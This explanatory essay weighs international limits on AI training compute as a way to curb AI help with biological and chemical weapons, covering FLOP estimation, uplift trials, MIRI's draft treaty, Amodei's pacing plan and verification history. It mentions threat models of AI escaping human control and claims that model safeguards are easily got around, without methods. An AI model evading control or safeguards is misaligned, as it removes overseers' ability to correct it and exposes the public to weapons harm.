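# International Limits on AI Training Compute to Prevent Help with Biological and Chemical Weapons

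## Training compute, weapons uplift and how a ceiling would work

A compute ceiling is an agreed limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI include one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify such agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The outright ceilings among them range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations per model. One reason people give for a ceiling, though seldom the only one, is that the most capable models may help untrained people make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025, several of the largest developers released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100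 experts.

A ceiling limits the compute used to train a model, but its purpose is to limit how much the model can help people make biological or chemical weapons. Justifying a ceiling therefore requires a way to measure both compute and this help, and some reason to think that models trained with more compute provide more of it.

### Counting the operations

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training consists of arithmetic, mostly on numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, while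 FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, in which case FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. In a worked example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3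 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active parameters.

Someone who knows nothing about a model's design can calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Epoch AI puts that share at 30 to 50% for large training runs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 A100s would need about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations. An international agreement would rely on this second method, since the operator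 of a data centre could confirm a declared figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

Estimates of training compute are imprecise. The European Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%, but outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction in its most confident estimates, and a factor of about 31 in its most speculative, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. An observer with only public information could easily mistake a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one that complied with a ceiling of 10^25, so enforcement would need records from developers or data centres.

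Definitions of training compute also differ in what they count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a broad mass of data. They would leave out fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, because in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the total and because later users repeat it endlessly. EU law counts compute cumulatively. The Commission's version includes the operations a developer uses to generate private training data, even for samples it discards. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, the technique of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These differences matter little for a reporting duty, but excluding the parent model would matter a good deal under a ceiling, because a parent trained before the agreement, or outside it, could pass on abilities without the compute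 used to develop them ever being counted.

### Why the limit would fall on compute

Governments would like to limit dangerous ability, and compute is a stand-in for it. Its main advantage is that a developer planning a run on tens of thousands of chips has to work out the compute in advance, as Heim and Koessler point out, whereas testers can establish a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. Forecasts of ability can be badly wrong. Early versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that partial credit would show steady improvement. They may be right, but the jumps still matter for tasks where only complete success counts.

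Heim and Koessler list further advantages of using compute. It costs little to measure, outsiders can verify it, and developers cannot reduce it without making the model less capable unless they change their training methods. It also rises with spending, so a compute limit spares small firms and universities, which have less to spend. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

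Acting before training has a narrower advantage for weapons risk than it seems, because an unreleased model on its developer's servers doesn't help outsiders. A government could allow the training, test the model and forbid its release. Acting before training matters more if someone might steal the model in the meantime, or if the developer would publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or monitor how people use it.

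Compute has well-known weaknesses as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler themselves call it "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's error in predicting data, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Risk also depends on matters outside any developer's control, such as how many people wish to do harm and how well a society copes with an attack. The relationship between compute and ability shifts from year to year, because algorithmic progress (better methods and data) lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Measuring training compute also misses the computation a model uses while answering, and a model that works longer on a question can do better with no extra training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this gap, and *Beyond Training*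 (2026) found no existing threshold regime that attaches any duty to the computation used in answering.

A single compute ceiling high enough for general-purpose models would not restrict most specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. These tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, and the quality of their data matters more, so Heim and Koessler doubted whether compute thresholds suit them at all. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

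Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should serve as a first filter. Developers would report and test models above a certain threshold, and the test results would determine which protections each model needs. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but lets the developer argue otherwise. Under a ceiling, the threshold alone would decide, because nobody could train a model above it and show that it was harmless. Heim and Koessler also held that stricter requirements should, other things equal, have higher thresholds, and a prohibition is about the strictest requirement possible. The general case for regulating by compute is sound, but it does not by itself support a ceiling at or below the level of today's best models.

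### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with a model and the internet or a control group with only the internet, then compare how well the groups do the same task. Reports are hard to compare because the word "uplift" is used differently across them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

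Suppose each group has 50 people, and 2 succeed in the control group and 6 in the group with the model. The success rate rises from 4% to 12%, which is an absolute uplift of 8 percentage points and a threefold relative uplift. On an easier task, 30 of 50 might succeed without the model and 45 with it. The absolute uplift would then be 30 percentage points, nearly four times as large, but the relative uplift would be only 1.5-fold.

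Several published results are ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists results from studies with human participants, including a ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy among 57 novices who worked at computers rather than in a laboratory. A ratio doesn't give the starting score, but it can limit how high that score could have been. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if 4.16 is a plain ratio of average scores, the control group averaged at most 24%.

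The choice of comparison can change the measured uplift as much as the choice of arithmetic. In the first example, imagine a third group of 50 with a free open-weight model, of whom 5 succeed. Compared with the internet alone, the new model still gives 8 points of uplift. Its marginal uplift, the help it gives beyond what freely available models and other sources already give, is 2 points. Developers have chosen different baselines for their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their safety policies call for stronger protections. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon used whatever was publicly available. The brief gives a good reason for using a fixed year, which is that if the baseline keeps rising,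 each new model can look like a small step while the total danger grows. For a ceiling, though, marginal uplift is the more useful figure, because a limit on future training doesn't remove anything people can already download.

Trials of this kind are hard to run well. Search engines now include AI answers, and members of a control group can consult a chatbot at home, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns. Either would usually make the measured uplift too small. Small samples are a bigger problem. In the example of 2 successes against 6, chance alone could easily produce the gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for modest effects and requiring strong statistical evidence. By the standard formula, its recommendations imply roughly 170 to 300 people in each group for a four-in-five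 chance of detecting the effect. Two of the laboratory studies in the 2026 collection had 8 and 10 participants in total. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to judge how far the results apply to weapons.

### From intent to a usable weapon

Making and using a biological or chemical weapon involves planning, acquiring materials and equipment, production, and delivery. A model's advice could help at each stage, but not equally. In planning, it mostly saves time, because much of the general information is already public. In acquisition, a model can explain what a person lacks but can't supply it, and the person still needs money and must get past suppliers' checks and legal controls. Production causes the most concern because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical sense people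 normally gain at the bench, and models have begun to supply some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The Frontier Model Forum also lists delivery among the stages that developers should test, but cautions that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials.

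A plot must pass every stage to succeed. If the stages are independent, help with one raises the overall chance of success by the same proportion, but by fewer percentage points. With hypothetical odds of 80% for planning, 20% for acquisition, 10% for production and 50% for delivery, the overall chance is 0.8%. A model that raised the odds of production to 30% would triple the overall chance to 2.4%, so a gain of 20 percentage points in production would add only 1.6 points overall. How much that increase matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

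Biological and chemical weapons differ in how much material is needed to cause mass casualties. A chemical weapon harms only the people its contents reach, so an attacker needs large quantities, and suppliers or police may notice the bulk purchases. Some biological agents reproduce and pass from person to person, so a small amount could in the worst case start an epidemic that spreads far from where it was released. Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, do not spread this way. The main obstacle is therefore more likely to be skill for biological weapons and supply for chemical ones, and a model's advice helps more directly with skill than with supply. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

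Two treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, but neither limits the training of AI models. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, along with the means to deliver them, but it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the convention, inspects declared military and industrial sites, and a member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection.

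## The case for a ceiling at or below today's frontier

One of the most detailed proposals for a compute ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how AI might escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until someone can do so safely. Biological weapons made by people with an AI's help are a secondary concern. But the treaty's ceiling is among the lowest proposed, and the paper explains the reasons for it at length.

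### A ban above 10^24 operations

Under the draft, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and give an international technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve each run in writing, and the technical body could pause any run that showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. Developers could not lower their count by switching to a different number format, because the draft uses whichever counting method gives the higher total.

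A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training (post-training) of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, so states can't stop people from using them. The draft therefore lets people keep using earlier models and limits only how much anyone may further train them.

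The technical body could also grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10^24, though the United States or China could veto it.

States would enforce these limits by moving every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored facilities. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the reporting level of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the reporting level unnoticed but would struggle to reach the ban.

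The draft also prohibits research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but think a ceiling would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, which would eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on consumer computers.

Advocates of limits set below what states already have cite arms control as a precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Both treaties went further than the draft in one way, because they required states to give up weapons they already owned.

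### Why the limit is so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the agreement's drafters chose the thresholds. Like Heim and Koessler, the drafters treat compute as a stand-in for dangerous ability. They think waiting to test the finished model would be too risky, because a superintelligent one might be impossible to contain.

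MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach superintelligence or any other dangerous ability. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and a model's error in predicting text, are not enough to work it out, because that error tracks ability only loosely and the forecasts assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI therefore favors caution and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

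MIRI thinks frontier models might be close to some of the dangerous abilities it cares about. It notes that AI companies have begun saying they "can't rule out substantial novice uplift on biological and chemical weapons development", and it cites anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up research inside those companies. MIRI doesn't develop the point about weapons further, but it says much more about research, partly because widely available AI systems that can do research would make the research ban harder to verify.

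MIRI also says that today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", presumably referring to the dangers of superintelligence. The two remarks are compatible, because a model could help a novice make a weapon while being far from able to destroy humanity on its own. But anyone who wants a ceiling because of weapons can't cite MIRI as believing current models are already too dangerous.

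MIRI wanted its limit to include a margin because it expected one to two years to pass before an agreement took effect, and better methods would make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable in the meantime. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, but MIRI gave this little weight. It put the reporting level at 10^22 because hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident and because models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

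The resulting ceiling is a little below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), and far below that used for the largest models. MIRI estimated that a training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI isn't committed to the exact figures and expects negotiators to change them.

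### The levels in other drafts

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, would prohibit models above the same figure, 10^24 FLOP. States would also regulate models above 10^21 FLOP and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. The preamble lists human misuse as a source of danger alongside uncontrolled AI. Unlike the later draft, this treaty would also ban the possession and use of models above the limit, which matters for weapons risk because a malicious user can get help from an old model as well as a new one.

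*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this treaty and several other proposals. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets two limits, one for ordinary developers and a higher one that binds even a joint international laboratory. Robert Trager and colleagues would require firms to get a licence to train large models, and the campaign group PauseAI would make approval depend on tests.

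| Draft | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24, with possible exceptions |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23 outside the joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | No fixed level; licence needed |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | No fixed level; depends on tests |

Scholefield and colleagues went on to recommend their own "conditional" treaty, which would let national AI safety institutes choose the compute threshold. The institutes would audit every model above it and have development paused if they found the risk unacceptable. The risk could come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, so serious help with weapons could be enough on its own to justify a pause. If the audits work, this arguably suits someone worried mainly about weapons better than a fixed ceiling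 does.

### Who wants a ceiling because of weapons

Proposals that justify a compute ceiling mainly by the risk of biological or chemical weapons are hard to find, even among those from 2025 and 2026. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists engineered pandemics as one of several risks that signatories might want to reduce, along with autonomous AI, military instability and unemployment. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new regulator is running. Their summary of the bill sets no compute level and doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concentrates on existential risk. It mainly proposes rules on how companies divide their compute among customers, development and safety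 research, and doesn't cap the size of training runs.

Weapons are part of the wider argument about slowing AI down. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) says the debate grew when Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), an August commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, says that calls for international agreements had grown after researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. These calls concern the use of AI to develop weapons, and Lewis considers them premature.

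Biosecurity specialists have proposed other remedies. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) wants clear triggers for action as well as voluntary safeguards. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants layered defences in place before AI-enabled weapons are shown to be effective.

### Building the argument from weapons

A case for a low ceiling based on weapons therefore has to borrow claims from people who were arguing for something else. It can be set out like this:

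1. The best models already help untrained people make biological or chemical weapons, or soon will.
2. Once that help has spread, nobody can take it back.
3. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will provide it.
4. Safeguards fail once outsiders have the model's weights, which are its trained parameters.
5. States should therefore limit training itself, at a level below today's frontier.

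An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, but called the evidence limited and contested. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes an index that combines several tests of biological ability, from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have clearly risen over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family, but only because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky questions. Even so, a high score doesn't show that a model could help a novice build a working weapon. The case for a ceiling also relies on the link between training compute and ability, which is loose.

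The claim about irreversibility also has support. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) observes that software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and is simple to modify, while AI chips are scarce and hard to make. He concludes that governments should control the hardware, though his main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers so heavily that defence is infeasible. But they think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, and they apply their claim of irreversible catastrophe only to AI that takes control. In the argument from weapons, the irreversible harms are the spread of the ability to make them and the deaths it causes.

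MIRI asserts that nobody can know a model's abilities before it is trained. For superintelligence, this is enough to justify acting early, because the finished model might itself be the danger. But an unreleased model doesn't help outsiders build weapons, so the weapons argument also needs the premise that some dangerous models will get out before anyone stops them, through theft or because the developer publishes them without realising what they can do.

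That extra premise has some support. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to steal or to learn from through distillation. Testing can also miss dangers. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, and suggests designing tests that could supply it. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to show that a model is safe. A ceiling is easier to justify on their view, since it restricts models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

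Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers of biological models chose to leave virus data out of training. But other people can fine-tune those models on virus data that is still online. Scher and colleagues also think the protections on models that developers still control are relatively easy to get around. If so, safeguards can fail without a leak. Neither source uses this to argue for a compute ceiling based on weapons risk. Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher quoted by Axios, wants controls on access to the data.

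Whether to set the ceiling below the frontier depends on how much safety margin states want. If current models are close to giving serious help with these weapons, a ceiling at the frontier leaves no margin, because better methods would soon make new models trained with the same compute dangerous. Finke argues more generally that even a cap below current levels wouldn't pause AI development, since data and algorithms would keep improving.

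MIRI's figures imply that a ceiling's margin could disappear before the treaty starts. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and a treaty takes one to two years to start, a run of 10^24 FLOP when the treaty started would match one of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it was drafted. That range includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would therefore permit new models about as capable as the good open-weight models of 2025. The research ban is supposed to stop the compute requirement from falling further after that, so a weapons treaty that uses MIRI's ceiling also has to include the ban or a plan to lower the ceiling over time.

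MIRI's cliff analogy is also harder to apply here. When the possible loss is human extinction, even a small chance of it can outweigh very large benefits. A biological attack could be terrible, but its expected harm is finite and has to be weighed against the harm a ceiling would do. As a hypothetical example, if a ceiling cut the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people from 0.5% to 0.3%, it would save 2,000 lives a year on average. That is a strong reason for a ceiling if the ceiling does little harm, but a weak one if it delays medicines that would have saved more people.

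The reason for a ceiling also affects when states could raise it. Finke suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, and stresses that those conditions should depend on the risk the signatories had in mind. Scher and colleagues would wait, perhaps for decades, until there was a proven science of keeping AI under control and strong controls on misuse. States that had adopted a ceiling only because of biological and chemical weapons could reasonably raise it once their defences against such attacks were good enough, even if no one yet knew how to control superintelligence.

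## The cases against using a ceiling for this purpose

People oppose a compute ceiling for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Some accept that AI may soon help people make biological weapons, but would rather regulate what models can do and how companies handle them. Others think the danger is too small to justify a limit on training, or doubt that rival states would agree to one.

### Regulating abilities and conduct

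Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, takes the threat seriously. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exposed new cybersecurity risks, he said that biological risks "may soon follow". By September he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists bioterrorism among his reasons for concern.

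In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The passage doesn't discuss a compute ceiling, but his objection covers one set at or below today's frontier, because it would end the training of larger models.

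He argues that whether someone can misuse a model to build a weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place ...". If that is right, compute is the wrong thing to limit. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publish it with no safeguards, while a developer with excellent safeguards could not train one with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, outlines the law that Amodei proposes instead. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models and could block both release and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks, with access like an employee's. A company would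 also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities.

The waiting period is meant to slow AI that builds better AI, so it does little about a novice asking a chatbot for help. The testing rules matter more here, and Amodei gave more detail about them in June. Models above a compute threshold would undergo tests in four areas, including biological weapons but not chemical weapons. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Compute would determine only which models are tested, which is close to the role Heim and Koessler gave it.

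In practice, Amodei is closer to the supporters of a ceiling than his remark about pausing suggests, because his capability thresholds could halt a training run. The AI Futures Project also defines pacing in terms of capability, as moderating when anyone develops AI above a specified level. These schemes differ from a ceiling mainly in their trigger, which is tested capability rather than compute.

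Anthropic has not ruled out a wider halt. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. It also said that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. That month, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble aeroplanes less and "weaponizable nuclear materials" more, which could call for tougher rules than his. These statements are hard to reconcile with calling a pause "undesirable", unless he means a pause now or one that China doesn't join.

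Anthropic is already trying out parts of the plan. It has delayed the pretraining of its next models from November to at least January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. The release pause is a good example of regulation by conduct, because it depends on the quality of the models' protections and not their size. By pausing, Anthropic also admitted that the protections weren't yet good enough, and it alone decides when they are.

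Amodei's plan has critics on both sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to raise the industry's standards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) also reports Amodei's response to the charge that such rules protect big companies. He says Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and exempt smaller ones. However, a low ceiling would outlaw Anthropic's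 next product, so Amodei has an interest at stake when he says a pause is undesirable.

A more serious gap in the plan is that an American law binds only American companies. Parekh notes that Amodei puts their lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a Chinese developer published an open-weight model with the same biological abilities, the American rules would have delayed their spread by a year at most. Amodei would respond with export controls on chips and American efforts to coordinate with China on safety. So his approach also depends on other states, though it requires less of them than a ceiling would.

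### Doubts about the threat

In an August 2026 commentary for CEPA, James Lewis calls biological weapons "easy to create, but hard to use". They are unpredictable and difficult to deploy, and they may infect the attacker. He says AI can help someone design a more sophisticated weapon but does not change the practical difficulties or the reasons for restraint.

Unlike Lewis, many other sceptics think production is hard as well, because it takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Either view casts doubt on a ceiling, because attackers don't need a model's advice if making a weapon is easy, and advice won't get them far if the difficulty is physical.

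The standard historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1980s and 1990s. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific degrees, and it spent years on biological weapons, but its attempts to use them caused no known deaths. The cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. An American sect had more success with a simpler biological attack in 1984. It contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, none of whom died.

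Preventing a model from helping with production brings less benefit when the weapon is hard to use. In the earlier hypothetical example, where delivery worked half the time, a model's help with production raised a plot's overall chance of success from 0.8% to 2.4%. If delivery worked only one time in twenty, the same help would raise it from 0.08% to 0.24%, so preventing that help would bring a tenth of the benefit.

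Sceptics can also point to measures that work whatever the attacker knows. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Governments can watch for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines, and both steps would also help against natural epidemics. A ceiling can prevent only the extra help that future models would give an attacker.

This case has weak points. Lewis is wrong that no one has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. The Japanese army used them in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and contaminated letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender of the letters was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Comparing that attack with Aum's failures suggests that expertise made much of the difference. If so, a model that passed on some of an expert's practical skill would remove a real obstacle, and Aum's failures would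 be a reason to worry about AI. Trials with novices are the best way to find out how much of that skill a model can pass on.

The deterrents Lewis describes also work better on governments than on the people a ceiling is meant to stop. An epidemic might reach a state's own soldiers and citizens, which gives a government reason to hold back, but Aum's leaders expected the end of the world. The arithmetic above is least reassuring about the worst kind of attack, one using an agent that spreads from person to person, because such an agent takes much less skill to deliver than one that doesn't.

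### Whether states would agree

Lewis's main argument is political and does not depend on his being right about the weapons. He sets three conditions for an international agreement on AI. First, states must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when many of them still remembered the Second World War. Second, they must all want to act on it. Third, the number of states negotiating must be small, because each additional participant makes agreement harder.

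Lewis thought in August that none of this held. The United States had lost the habit of negotiating formal agreements with its opponents. China had expressed concern about the use of AI as a weapon but seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking was unclear. Lewis considers the United Nations too large a forum to start in. Talks between the United States and China alone would be simpler, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join. He also thinks companies should not take part as equals of states.

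He also warns that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional weapons, he says, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A state could use the same tactic with a compute ceiling, because it is a single number. If a state's largest models used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would lose little under a ceiling of 10^25 and could present accepting it as a concession. A ceiling of 10^24 would be fairer in this sense because it would restrict both countries' programmes, but both would find it harder to accept for the same reason.

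The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that even a signed agreement might do harm, and recommends talking without signing. Its example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which supporters of a ceiling cite as a success. The treaty appeared to work for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without limits, and the other navies were left organised around rules their rival no longer followed.

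The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the naval powers had scrapped ships that took years to replace, while states under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep most of their AI chips in monitored buildings. If one state broke the treaty, the others could resume large training runs fairly quickly. But they would have missed out on the research they could have done in the meantime, and a state that had secretly continued its research could be well ahead.

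Past arms control agreements have had mixed results. *AI and Arms Control* contrasts the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which has worked remarkably well, with failed attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. It argues that a complete ban on military AI is infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, and that rules on particular uses are more promising. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be such a rule, but the existing conventions already forbid making the weapons by any method. A ceiling restricts the general technology, which is harder to get states to give up.

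### Verifying the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest test of Lewis's argument. In some ways it met his conditions. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the convention's text. But they were giving up weapons that American officials, at least, thought had little military value, and neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks that about frontier AI.

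The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections. The Soviet Union exploited the lack of inspections by joining the convention and secretly expanding its weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

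Members then tried to add verification. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol, and by 2001 its chairman had a full draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, created an organisation to visit some of them, and let members that suspected cheating request an investigation at short notice. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol wouldn't catch a determined cheat, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that inspectors might expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss compliance and verification again.

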